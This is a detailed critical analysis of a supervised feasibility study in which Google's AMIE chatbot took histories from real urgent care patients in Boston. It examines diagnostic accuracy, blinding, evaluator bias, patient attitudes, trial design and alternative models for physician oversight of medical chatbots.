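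Rodman and Koshy then compared each of AMIE's lists with the final diagnosis. Each scored the lists independently on the five-point Bond/Graber scale, and they settled disagreements by discussion. A list scored 5 if it contained the actual diagnosis and 4 if it contained something very close, and both scores counted as correct. Physicians who had not helped choose the final diagnoses would have been a better choice for this job, because deciding what counts as "very close" takes judgement.

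### How often AMIE's list was right

The table shows how often the final diagnosis, or one very close to it, appeared near the top of AMIE's list. The confidence intervals use the same standard formula as those for the paper's other percentages.

| Part of the list | Correct cases out of 98 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis | 55 | 56% | 46–66% |
| First three | 73 | 74% | 66–83% |
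| First five | 83 | 85% | 78–92% |
| First seven | 88 | 90% | 84–96% |

Anything after the seventh diagnosis added no further matches. Yesil gives the same 90% for the peer-reviewed version.

Of the 88 lists counted as correct, 80 included the actual diagnosis and eight included something very close. Counting only exact matches would lower the result from 90% to 82%. The looser standard is reasonable for a pre-visit chat, since a very close diagnosis can still point the clinician in the right direction. Eight of the ten lists that missed scored 3, so most were not wildly wrong. Brodeur and colleagues don't name the ten missed conditions, so a reader can't tell whether they were as minor as a mild rash or as serious as a blood clot.

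How much of the list matters depends on the reader. A clinician can use seven possible diagnoses as a reminder of what to rule out, while a patient is more likely to remember the first one or two. The first diagnosis was wrong in 43 cases.

There is no equivalent score for the treating clinicians. A fair one would be hard to produce, because in 35 cases the clinician's own opinion became the final diagnosis, which would make the clinician right by definition.

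#### Diagnoses without a confirming test

After the study, Rodman recorded how each final diagnosis had come about. His labels overlap, but the published totals are enough to separate them:

| Basis of the final diagnosis | Cases |
|---|---|
| Treating clinician's judgement alone | 35 |
| Specialist's judgement, without a test | 17 |
| Test, without a specialist | 32 |
| Both a test and a specialist | 14 |

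The final diagnosis therefore had no confirming test in 52 of the 98 cases, which is normal in primary care. Few doctors would order a scan for a sore back that is already improving, and a scan might not explain the pain anyway. But without a confirming test, the correct diagnosis is less certain, as Brodeur and colleagues accept.

In the 35 cases that rested on the treating clinician's judgement, anchoring on AMIE's list could also have raised AMIE's score.

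The 46 cases with a confirming test are better evidence of AMIE's accuracy. It was still high in these cases, though somewhat lower than in the other 52, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### The blinded comparison

The researchers also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating clinicians. Eight internists served as clinical evaluators, with three assigned to each case. They rated each differential diagnosis and each plan from 1 to 5, then compared the two versions side by side. The results use the median of the three ratings.

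The final-diagnosis panel took the clinicians' diagnoses and plans from the medical records. These would have been easy to tell apart from AMIE's if left unchanged. A doctor's note might read "cough, likely lisinopril, switch to losartan, recheck 4 wks", while AMIE writes full sentences and longer lists. The researchers therefore disguised the source in two ways.

The researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one, which was usually the clinician's. If the clinician had written down two possibilities, the evaluators saw only AMIE's first two. This prevented AMIE from gaining credit just for listing more conditions. It also meant that the comparison didn't measure the effects of a longer list, which can catch an unusual illness but can also frighten the patient or lead to unnecessary tests.

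Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote both versions of the plans in the style of a chatbot. Every plan had three headings, for diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, with exactly two steps of 10 to 20 words under each. The instructions also prohibited adding or removing anything, which can conflict with this format. The doctor's note about lisinopril contains no diagnostic tests, so Gemini would have to fill the two diagnosis steps with something. A plan with five tests would have to combine them into two steps, which could make it look tidier and less demanding than it was.

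#### What the evaluators preferred

In the side-by-side comparison, the evaluators rated the two sets of diagnoses equal in 67 cases, preferred the clinician's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. Their preferences were split more evenly on the plans, with 47 ties, 26 preferences for the clinician's and 25 for AMIE's.

The separate ratings showed more of a difference. "Favourable" below means a score of 4 or 5.

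| Measure | AMIE: favourable | Clinicians: favourable | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of differential diagnosis | 81 of 98 | 90 of 98 | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of plan | 81 | 92 | 0.1 |
| Safety of plan | 91 | 93 | 1.0 |
| Practicality of plan | 92 | 98 | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of plan | 83 | 95 | 0.004 |

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if AMIE and the clinicians were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference "statistically significant" when its *p*-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the clinicians' plans were more practical and better value for money, while the other three differences could be due to chance.

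Brodeur and colleagues attribute much of the clinicians' lead to AMIE's lack of access to records and physical examination, which left it with a longer list of possibilities that would take more time and money to investigate. A clinician who can see when the invented patient started lisinopril might switch the drug and wait, while AMIE might also recommend a chest X-ray and a breathing test. The evaluators judged practicality "given the context of our health system", which also favoured clinicians who worked in that system every day.

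The March preprint had already reported the clinicians' lead, though Yesil presents it as a result of peer review softening earlier claims about AMIE.

AMIE's plans still did well overall, but two received an unfavourable score for safety, while none of the clinicians' plans did. Two plans are too few to establish a difference, and neither patients nor clinicians saw AMIE's plans. Such scores would matter more if a later version gave its plans directly to patients.

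#### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

As with the safety stops, a study this small can miss a real difference. With 98 cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the 26-to-25 split on plans runs from AMIE being preferred 13 percentage points more often to the clinicians being preferred 15 points more often. For diagnoses, it runs from a 6-point lead for AMIE to a 16-point lead for the clinicians.

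To show that AMIE is about as good as the clinicians, researchers would need a *non-inferiority* test, in which they choose in advance the largest disadvantage they would accept and check that the whole confidence interval stays within it. With a limit of 10 percentage points, AMIE would have failed on both diagnoses and plans, because the clinicians' true lead could be larger than that. Liévin and colleagues described AMIE's plans as non-inferior in their study with actors. The Boston researchers claim only "similar" quality, and Yesil is right that their study doesn't establish equivalence.

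The result for appropriateness needs particular caution. Testing five measures at once increases the chance of a false positive, so the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests. If the published *p*-value of 0.1 includes the correction, as their description implies, the original was about 0.02. The correction is sound practice, but a result this close to the significance threshold is weak evidence that the plans were equally appropriate.

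Nearly nine in ten plans from each side received the top safety score, which left little room for the better set of plans to score higher. Most urgent care complaints in the study were also fairly minor, so a poor plan would often have been harmless.

Many clinicians had read AMIE's transcript, so the study didn't compare AMIE with clinicians working alone. Reading the transcript added to the clinicians' advantage, as Brodeur and colleagues point out, but it may also have made their diagnoses more like AMIE's. A clinic deciding whether to use AMIE would learn more from comparing clinicians who had its report with clinicians who didn't.

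### Did the blinding work?

The researchers asked the evaluators to guess which version came from AMIE. The evaluators guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. Brodeur and colleagues treat the 59% as a sign that the blinding was robust, presumably because it is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

But the 59% is a share of all 98 cases, including those in which the evaluators made no guess. They guessed in about 82 cases and were right in 58, so roughly 70% of their guesses were correct. Random guessing in those 82 cases would have produced about 41 correct guesses, or 42% of all cases. The paper's confidence interval for the 59% runs from 49% to 69%, which excludes 42%. The evaluators did clearly better than chance, although the blinding hid the source some of the time.

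According to the paper's outline of the study, three evaluators per case rated the conversation as well as the diagnoses and plans. The conversation included AMIE's list of diagnoses, so evaluators who had read it recently might have recognized the same conditions in the same order when rating the diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues don't say which task came first. Using different evaluators for the conversations would have avoided this problem.

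Some correct guesses may also have come from real differences in quality. An evaluator who sees one sensible plan and one with too many tests might guess that the doctor wrote the sensible one. The guesses therefore don't prove whether the evaluators were biased or in whose favour. The researchers could check whether the clinicians still lead on cost and practicality in the cases where evaluators guessed wrong or did not guess.

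#### The audit of the rewritten text

Study staff also checked whether the disguise had changed the medical content. They compared original and rewritten versions in 30 cases for AMIE and 30 for the clinicians. They flagged three important changes in AMIE's text, one addition and two alterations of existing information, and found none in the clinicians' text.

If each flag came from a different case, Gemini changed something important in 10% of AMIE's sample. At that rate, about ten of the 98 AMIE versions would contain such a change, enough to affect a close comparison. Brodeur and colleagues don't say whether the changes made AMIE look better or worse, or whether anyone corrected them before the evaluators saw the text. They also mention an audit of 270 outputs without explaining how that number relates to the 30 cases on each side. The three flags show that the rewriting sometimes changed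 the meaning, although the researchers write that the audit "ensured semantic integrity".

### Who the evaluators were

Going by their initials, six of the eight evaluators worked at the hospital, one at its parent organization and one at Massachusetts General Hospital, also in Boston. None appears to have worked for Google. All eight were authors of the paper, and one, Marc Cohen, is among the five jointly credited with leading the study.

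Local doctors were well placed to judge whether a plan would work in Boston. But as authors, they might have wanted AMIE to succeed, and as colleagues of the treating clinicians, they might have recognized and favoured the clinic's usual practices. Taking the median of three ratings doesn't remove a preference that all three raters share.

Evaluators who had also supervised chats never rated the ones they had supervised, but a doctor who had watched 15 other chats would be familiar with AMIE's typical responses and might identify its diagnoses more easily. A panel from another hospital that had no part in writing the paper would have been more convincing. Brodeur and colleagues also don't report how closely the three evaluators of each case agreed.

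### Ratings of the conversations

The evaluators used two established sets of questions to rate AMIE's conversations. One comes from PACES, a practical examination for doctors in the United Kingdom. The other, Patient-Centered Communication Best Practices, covers building a relationship, gathering information and responding to emotions. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* had used similar ratings for conversations with actors.

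AMIE received the top mark for exploring the main complaint in 97 of 98 conversations, for asking about other symptoms in 96, and for empathy in 92. It scored slightly lower on taking the patient's medical history, with 83 top marks and two unfavourable ratings. Family history had four unfavourable ratings, the most of any item.

The evaluators' independence matters more for these ratings than for the diagnoses and plans, because the evaluators weren't blinded. Brodeur and colleagues refer at one point to "blinded physicians", but the evaluators were asked how well "the AI" had done. They also had no conversations between clinicians and patients to compare, so the ratings can't show that AMIE interviewed patients better than a doctor would.

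Patients rated AMIE lower than the evaluators did on all four questions that both groups answered, which covered addressing concerns, checking understanding, showing empathy and looking after the patient's welfare. Most patients' ratings were still favourable. Brodeur and colleagues cite research showing that doctors and patients often disagree about how good a consultation was. An evaluator may give credit for a well-phrased expression of sympathy that the patient knows was written by software. The patient's answer seems more important on a question such as whether AMIE was empathetic.

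### What patients thought of AI and of AMIE

Patients answered questions from the General Attitudes towards AI Scale before the chat, after it, and after their appointment. They rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I am impressed by what artificial intelligence can do" and "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous".

Patients' attitudes toward AI became more positive after the chat and stayed that way after the appointment. They saw AI as more useful and had fewer concerns about it. The improvement was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), so it was probably not due to random variation, but the *p*-value doesn't measure how large it was.

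The debrief just before the second survey may explain some of the change, and patients may also have wanted to please researchers who were paying them. A comparison group that had the same video call and debrief, but filled in an ordinary questionnaire instead of chatting with AMIE, could have separated these influences from the effect of AMIE.

Many patients were also unsure about AMIE itself after the chat. Fewer than half agreed that it would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half agreed that it was honest and trustworthy. Unfavourable answers made up less than 10% on every question in that set, and many patients chose the neutral option. That seems sensible, since patients can judge from a chat whether AMIE is polite but not where it stores the conversation.

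Brodeur and colleagues interpret patients' improved attitudes toward AI as growing trust, but general enthusiasm for AI is different from trust in a particular chatbot. A patient can be impressed by AMIE's questions and still not want Google to see the answers. Patients answered the questions about confidentiality and honesty only after the chat, so the study can't show whether using AMIE changed their trust on those points.

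Most patients said they would be happy to use AMIE again. More than a fifth of patients declined to rate it on some items, including whether it had involved them in treatment decisions. The researchers had told AMIE to leave those decisions to the clinician.

### Interviews with 20 patients

Interviews with 20 of the 100 patients who completed a chat help explain these answers. The researchers looked for recurring themes in the interview notes but didn't report how many patients held each view.

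Patients said they had joined partly out of curiosity and partly to organize their thoughts before a short appointment. Many were sceptical at first but warmed to AMIE during the chat. They described it as empathetic and human-like, liked its plain language, and felt less intimidated or pressured than they often did in a clinic. This may help patients who tend to forget questions or play down symptoms in front of a doctor.

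The patients' main worries were privacy and whether AMIE could handle complicated or high-risk problems. They considered it suitable for primary care questions but not for emergencies. They also wanted clearer information about its safeguards and about how their data would reach their clinician.

Of the interviewees, 15% were Black or African American, compared with 26% of the 98 patients in the analysis. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier study of a different health chatbot in which some patients, particularly from groups with historical reasons to distrust the health system, trusted it more because it was convenient and nonjudgmental. The Boston study interviewed about three Black patients, too few to show much about whether AMIE had a similar effect. Patients who agreed to an extra interview were probably more interested in the chatbot than those who declined, so the interviews may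 understate how many people disliked it.

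## Why the study tested feasibility under supervision

Brodeur and colleagues describe the Boston project as a *single-arm feasibility study*. "Single-arm" means that every patient had the same supervised chat before the visit, with no comparison group. The researchers tested feasibility because they wanted to know whether the arrangement would work safely in a busy clinic before anyone spent years studying whether it improves care.

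Doctors usually test a new drug in a few dozen people first, to look for obvious harms and settle on a dose, and test its benefits in hundreds or thousands of patients later. With AMIE, many of the early unknowns were more practical, such as whether patients could share a screen and whether the report would reach the clinician in time.

Answering such questions early can save a later trial a lot of money. In Boston, clinicians hadn't had a chance to read the report in 27% of the visits for which they returned a survey. If reading the report shortened a visit by four minutes, but clinicians missed it in 27% of visits, the average saving would fall to 2.9 minutes. The number of patients needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size, so this delivery problem alone would nearly double the size of the trial (1 ÷ 0.73² ≈ 1.9), which would cost much more than fixing the emails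 first.

### One clinic and 100 completed chats

Recruitment ended at 100 completed chats, when 120 patients had signed consent forms. Brodeur and colleagues don't explain why they also set a limit of 200 consents, but it was useful because it kept recruitment from continuing indefinitely if too few patients finished a chat. Recruitment would have reached 200 consents first only if fewer than half of the patients who signed had finished a chat, and the researchers would then have learned that the arrangement didn't work.

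The clinic's patient volume was a sound reason for choosing this sample size, but similarity to the earlier studies with actors was a weaker one. In those studies, AMIE and the physicians worked through the same scenarios, so 100 scenarios gave 100 direct comparisons. A real patient can't have the same first consultation twice, so the Boston study could show much less about how AMIE compares with a doctor, despite its similar size.

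The study's 100 completed chats were enough to assess feasibility. Of the 114 patients who started, 88% finished (95% confidence interval about 82% to 94%). Researchers who want 1,000 completed chats could therefore expect to need between 1,070 and 1,220 patients to start, as long as patients were again paid and had live help with the technology.

Researchers sometimes set a pass mark for a feasibility study in advance, such as a completion rate of at least 80%. Brodeur and colleagues don't mention one, so they judged the completion rate "high" after seeing it. Most readers would probably agree, but the study could more easily have failed if it had been held to a pass mark.

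Google's description of the study's purpose also leaned towards a favourable result. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) described the goal as "to demonstrate the system's safety", using measures such as the number of interruptions. They added that the team had already seen "strong indications of safety", a month before the preprint came out. It would have been more neutral to describe the goal as finding out whether AMIE was safe. The team had at least fixed its main outcomes and the criteria for a safety stop beforehand.

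Using a single clinic kept the work manageable, with one ethics board, one group of supervising physicians and one way of delivering reports. Brodeur and colleagues accept that using one clinic may limit how widely the results apply, but argue that a busy urban teaching practice has realistic time pressures and a varied mix of complaints. The time pressures are realistic, but a rural clinic with two doctors couldn't easily find seven internists to watch chats, and its patients might live an hour from the nearest emergency department.

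The researchers also describe their participants as "all-comers", by which they seem to mean that the study covered both telehealth and in-person visits. The term is too broad for a study that excluded people who had several complaints, lacked a computer or had a main language other than English.

### Claims that need a comparison group

Many urgent care complaints go away without treatment, so even if every patient in the study had been well eight weeks later, most of them might have recovered anyway. To judge AMIE's effect, researchers would need to know how similar patients fared without the chat.

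The same is true of several other benefits that people might hope for:

| Possible claim | What the Boston study recorded | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients recover faster | Their final diagnoses after eight weeks | Recovery with and without a chat |
| Visits are shorter | Patients' opinions of how efficient the visit was | Timed visits with and without AMIE's report |
| Clinicians make fewer mistakes | AMIE's accuracy, but not the clinicians' | Missed diagnoses with and without the report |
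| Patients still attend their visits | 98 of 100 attended | Attendance among patients who had no chat |
| Waiting for the visit is safer | No safety stops | Emergencies and other harm during the wait, with and without a chat |

Brodeur and colleagues point out that only 2% of patients missed the appointment, but AMIE's effect on attendance can't be judged from that figure alone. If 5% of similar patients normally miss one, AMIE may have encouraged people to come. If almost everyone normally attends, the chat made no difference or slightly discouraged them. The researchers suspect that the study attracted patients who were already keen to be seen, which would raise attendance whatever AMIE did.

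The last row matters because waiting for an appointment has risks even without a chat. A patient with a new complaint may spend five days searching the internet, or ignore a symptom that is getting worse. Chats could do some harm and still make patients safer overall if they sent enough people to hospital in time. A single-arm study can count problems during the chats, but it can't show whether the chats prevented more problems than they caused.

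#### Would two groups of 50 have been better?

The researchers could have assigned half of the 100 patients to AMIE and half to the usual wait. This would have made the study look more rigorous but not much more informative. Suppose clinicians normally miss the correct diagnosis in 10% of these visits. The usual-care group of 50 would then have about five missed diagnoses. Even if clinicians with AMIE's report missed none, the *p*-value would be 0.056 (Fisher's exact test), just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

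A more realistic aim would be to halve the error rate from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers need about 430 patients in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

Visit length is easier to study than errors because every visit provides a measurement, while most visits contain no error. If visit lengths have a standard deviation of eight minutes, about 250 patients in each group would be enough to detect a saving of two minutes. That total of about 500 is still five times the size of the Boston study. Recruiting 860 patients to compare errors would take nearly six years at the study's pace of 100 completed chats in 35 weeks.

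A single arm was therefore a reasonable choice for this clinic. The team could still have made some rough comparisons with little extra work, since the practice had more than 1,300 other urgent care visits in the same months. Its records could probably show how many of those patients missed their appointments. The comparison would be weak because the participants were younger and may have had simpler problems, but it would give some context for the 2%.

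### Why a physician watched every chat

Most earlier chatbots tested with real patients had a narrower role. According to Brodeur and colleagues, some worked on advice lines or in telehealth, and others collected a history before a specialist consultation. AMIE also told patients which conditions might explain their symptoms. A wrong diagnosis can persuade someone to stay at home, which is more serious than the minute wasted by a badly worded question.

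Babylon Health's symptom checker, which predated large language models, had already shown why unsupervised medical software might worry doctors. It questioned patients and advised them on what to do next without a clinician checking each case. Evaluations found that its accuracy varied, particularly in specialist fields, and critics feared that it would misdiagnose and harm patients.

Brodeur and colleagues cite more recent evidence that language-model chatbots working outside the health system, without human oversight, may *undertriage* patients, meaning that they treat a problem as less urgent than it is. They also cite work showing that patients can't always tell inadequate medical advice from adequate advice. They conclude that developers can't count on patients to provide any of the oversight.

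These weaknesses are more dangerous together. If a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to try an antacid, a patient who trusts it might go to bed when a more sceptical one might still call an ambulance. A disclaimer helps only if it makes patients doubt the advice when it is wrong. AMIE's polite, fluent manner could make that doubt less likely, because patients may assume that a well-written answer is sound.

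General-purpose chatbots sometimes give poor medical answers. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". The figure covers all five products together, so it isn't an error rate for Gemini, the model family behind AMIE. It also measures answers to questions, while AMIE conducts an interview before suggesting anything. But the rate is high enough to be a reason not to assume a related system is safe without checking.

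The Boston team arguably supervised AMIE more closely than it had to. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and every patient had an appointment within five days, so a mistake by AMIE was less likely to be disastrous than one by a chatbot that people use on their own. The team could have let patients chat unsupervised and had a physician read the transcript an hour later.

Still, live supervision was the better choice for the first real patients. Nobody knew how often AMIE would make a dangerous mistake outside a simulation, and screening had missed two patients with undisclosed pregnancy and mental health concerns. Catching an error an hour late would usually be harmless, but not if a patient had just mentioned a plan for suicide.

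### Other ways to oversee a medical chatbot

Researchers and companies have tried several alternatives, which differ in who checks the chatbot, when they check it, and what the patient can read before then.

A version of AMIE that Google tested with actors withheld its advice and left the decisions to an overseeing physician. The physician didn't have to be present during the interview, so one doctor could review several cases in a row.

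The 15-minute deadline suggests that patients using Mo, Alan Health's chatbot, see a reply before a physician rates it, though Brodeur and colleagues don't say so explicitly. In the Therabot trial, the team monitored every response and contacted patients after an inappropriate reply or an immediate safety concern.

The American telehealth provider Included Health has tested a looser arrangement for its own assistant, which is separate from AMIE. The assistant sorts questions by risk and can answer standard-risk ones immediately. During a seven-week pilot, the company offered it to half of its patient population and manually reviewed all clinical interactions every day.

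| System | Who checks | When | What can reach the patient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | Supervising physician | During the chat | Every message, including possible diagnoses |
| AMIE with actors, advice withheld | Overseeing physician | After the interview | Questions, but no individual advice |
| Mo | Physician | Within 15 minutes of each reply | Probably the reply |
| Therabot | Trial team | Through continuing monitoring | The reply |
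| Included Health's assistant | Clinical reviewers | Daily | Answers to standard-risk questions |

Brodeur and colleagues mention two further approaches. Hippocratic AI limits its patient-facing agents to low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks, and the agents can hand over to a nurse. Other services have licensed clinicians review the transcript, and prescribe medicines only after a physician has looked at the case.

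#### Blocking bad advice and responding quickly

No arrangement in the table is best at everything, but withholding advice until a physician approves it gives patients the strongest protection against a wrong diagnosis. The Boston supervisors could correct a mistake only after the patient had seen it.

But a physician who reviews the case later can't respond if the patient becomes dangerously ill during the interview. Suppose the invented patient with the cough types at eleven at night that her tongue is swelling. A physician supervising live would tell her to call an ambulance. With delayed review, getting that advice would depend on AMIE recognizing the emergency, unless the software also alerted someone on duty.

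The two protections can work together. AMIE could have shown its list of diagnoses to the Boston physician first, and to the patient only after the physician approved it. With the physician already on the call, this would have added perhaps a minute. It would also have let the researchers count how often the physician changed the list. But patients would no longer have seen AMIE's own explanation, which the researchers wanted to test.

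Delayed review takes much less physician time than live supervision. If a physician needed ten minutes to read each transcript and approve the advice, covering all 1,452 urgent care visits would take 242 hours, compared with 1,089 hours to supervise them live in 45-minute sessions. The ten minutes is an assumption, and carefully checking a long history might take more. A physician with a long queue might also start approving cases after a glance.

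Included Health's results are encouraging for looser oversight. According to the company, its clinical reviewers found the assistant very safe, and it needlessly handed over 65% fewer standard-risk questions. Patients' experience was similar to that of a comparison group. However, the company was reporting on its own pilot and has an interest in the product. Under daily review, a wrong answer can also go uncorrected for up to a day, so the design depends heavily on the software sorting questions correctly. For example, it may need to ask how suddenly a headache began before treating the question as standard-risk.

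Patients' and clinicians' time matters as well as safety. Mo's patients can get an answer without booking a session with a doctor, whereas the Boston patients had to find a time when a physician was free, which removed one of the main attractions of a chatbot.

### The dispute over live supervision

Brodeur and colleagues call live supervision the "gold standard". The term is reasonable for speed of response, but less so for keeping bad advice from patients, because the version of AMIE that withholds advice is stricter.

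The researchers also call their results "a critical step" towards using conversational AI in patient care. A critic can answer that they tested AMIE together with a physician, so the results provide much less evidence about AMIE alone. The physician helped patients log in, asked about a possible emergency, corrected a date and spoke to everyone afterwards. Without the physician, some patients would never have started, and others would have left with a mistake or an unanswered question.

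The seriousness of this objection depends on how a clinic would use AMIE. The study tested the right thing for a clinic that puts a doctor on every call, but few clinics could afford that. More likely, patients would chat alone and the clinician would read the report before the visit. Those patients would have neither the live supervision nor the debrief, so the Boston results would be too optimistic for them.

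The researchers could reply that an ethics board would have had good reason to reject an unsupervised first study, so the realistic choice was between a supervised study and further work with actors. Supervision also produced evidence that actors could not provide. The physicians' comments identify help that an unsupervised patient would have missed, such as clearer advice on when to seek emergency care. Developers can now test whether AMIE gives that advice clearly.

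Before any unsupervised use, Brodeur and colleagues expect further studies with physicians closely involved to identify which cases an AI system can handle alone. At first a person would be "in the loop", so the system couldn't act without them. Later the person might be "on the loop", watching the system and stepping in when necessary. They say autonomous use would also require studies in which nobody screens out emergencies beforehand.

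Residents also gain freedom gradually, as evidence of their competence builds up. But a resident remains the same person from month to month, whereas Google can quickly replace the model behind AMIE, and did so halfway through the study. A clinic that relaxed its supervision after 1,000 good chats would need a rule for what to do after an update. For example, it could return to live supervision for the first 50 chats and repeat a fixed set of tests with simulated emergencies.

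Supervised studies can't answer every question about unsupervised use. If patients behave differently when a doctor is watching, another 10,000 supervised chats will contain the same distortion. Researchers would eventually have to loosen the supervision for some low-risk patients, chosen at random, and see what changes.

### Independent reactions

Outside commentators on the *Lancet* paper have responded favourably to supervised history taking and more cautiously to anything beyond it. Yesil, a physician who specializes in clinical biochemistry and works on health AI, concludes that the study shows that AMIE took histories safely under strict oversight but does not establish that it can make decisions alone. Yesil expects clinics to use such tools to help with intake and reduce paperwork, not to diagnose patients independently.

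That is a sensible reading of the safety evidence. The prediction about paperwork goes beyond the study's evidence, because the study didn't measure how long clinicians spent writing notes. Some clinicians complained that AMIE's report gave them extra reading. A detailed summary could still save time if clinicians could copy parts of it into the patient's record, but in Boston they received it by email.

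Campbell (2026), in *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk*, is more enthusiastic, arguing that a chatbot can restore the chance for patients to tell their story without interruption, which short appointments have taken away. The interviews with patients give this some support, since several felt less pressured with AMIE than in a clinic. But the study had no recordings of ordinary consultations for comparison, so it can't show whether uninterrupted time improved the histories.

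Campbell also writes that the AI got the diagnosis right 90% of the time, but that figure counts a match anywhere on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. In 33 of the 88 cases with a match, the match wasn't first, so a patient who believed the first suggestion would have been wrong. Campbell thinks doctors "still matter" because they can see and hear the patient and use the medical record to order more precise tests.

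*AMIE* (2026), from the Lebanese news site Libnanews, is closer to Yesil's position. It summarizes the study as evidence about the usefulness and limits of medical AI under supervision, but not as proof that AMIE is effective on its own.

None of these reactions is a detailed critique by a specialist in clinical trials, and none discusses the change of model or the evaluators' links to the study. The reactions are useful mainly as evidence of how people outside the project understood the results.

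Some stronger praise for AMIE concerns different research. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, says the most advanced systems can now match or surpass doctors in specific tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing. He was commenting on the June 2026 *Nature* papers about AMIE and another system, MIRA. That AMIE paper used patient actors rather than real patients at the Boston clinic.

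### The randomized study with Included Health

Google announced its next study before it published the Boston results. On 3 February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen wrote that the company would work with Included Health to test conversational AI in a randomized controlled trial of virtual care (care by video, phone or message). The researchers plan to recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare the AI with standard clinical practice.

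In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients use the AI. With enough patients, the two groups should be similar in age, illness and enthusiasm for technology, so a difference in their results is likely to come from the AI. Such a trial would supply the comparison that the Boston study lacked.

The study still needed approval from an ethics board when Google announced it. Google's announcement doesn't give the number of patients, the main outcomes or the form of supervision. The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (July 2026) describes the partnership but gives no results.

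It also leaves open which system the patients will use. Schaekermann and Chen say that "our AI" draws on several Google projects, including AMIE, one that interprets data from wearable devices, and one that helps people find health information online. A good result might therefore apply to a new combined system rather than to the version of AMIE that the Boston patients used.

#### What the new study could settle

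A large randomized trial could show whether patients get the right diagnosis sooner, have shorter visits, and need fewer follow-up appointments. Recruiting nationwide would also include patients and clinicians from outside a single Boston teaching practice. A large enough trial could detect harms that 100 chats would probably miss.

How many of these gaps it closes will depend on details that Google has not announced, most importantly how the chats are supervised. If a physician watches every chat in the AI group and the other group gets ordinary care, the AI group will also get extra attention from a doctor, and researchers won't be able to tell whether the chatbot or the doctor made the difference. To avoid this, they could give both groups the same short call with a physician, or have physicians review the AI's advice afterwards, as they would in normal use.

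Live supervision would be hard to provide on a national scale. *SymptomAI*, a separate Google Research study, randomly assigned 13,917 participants to one of five experimental AI agents that interviewed them about their symptoms. Supervising each participant for 45 minutes would take about 10,400 hours of physician time. *SymptomAI* shows that Google can recruit thousands of people for research on medical conversations, but it compared agents only with each other, so it doesn't show how an agent compares with usual care.

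The researchers will also have to decide how to handle patients who don't finish. The Boston analysis left out 16 of the 114 who started a chat, because they didn't complete it or missed the appointment. That is acceptable when describing only the patients who took part fully. In a randomized trial, leaving such people out of the AI group alone would make that group look better, since those who remained would tend to be more comfortable with technology. The usual solution is to analyse all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they finished.

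Even a successful trial will probably leave some gaps. Because care is virtual, the trial can't show how a chatbot's report affects a visit where the clinician examines the patient in person. People without a suitable device or internet connection may again be unable to take part. The trial also won't show how the AI handles emergencies if staff screen them out first.
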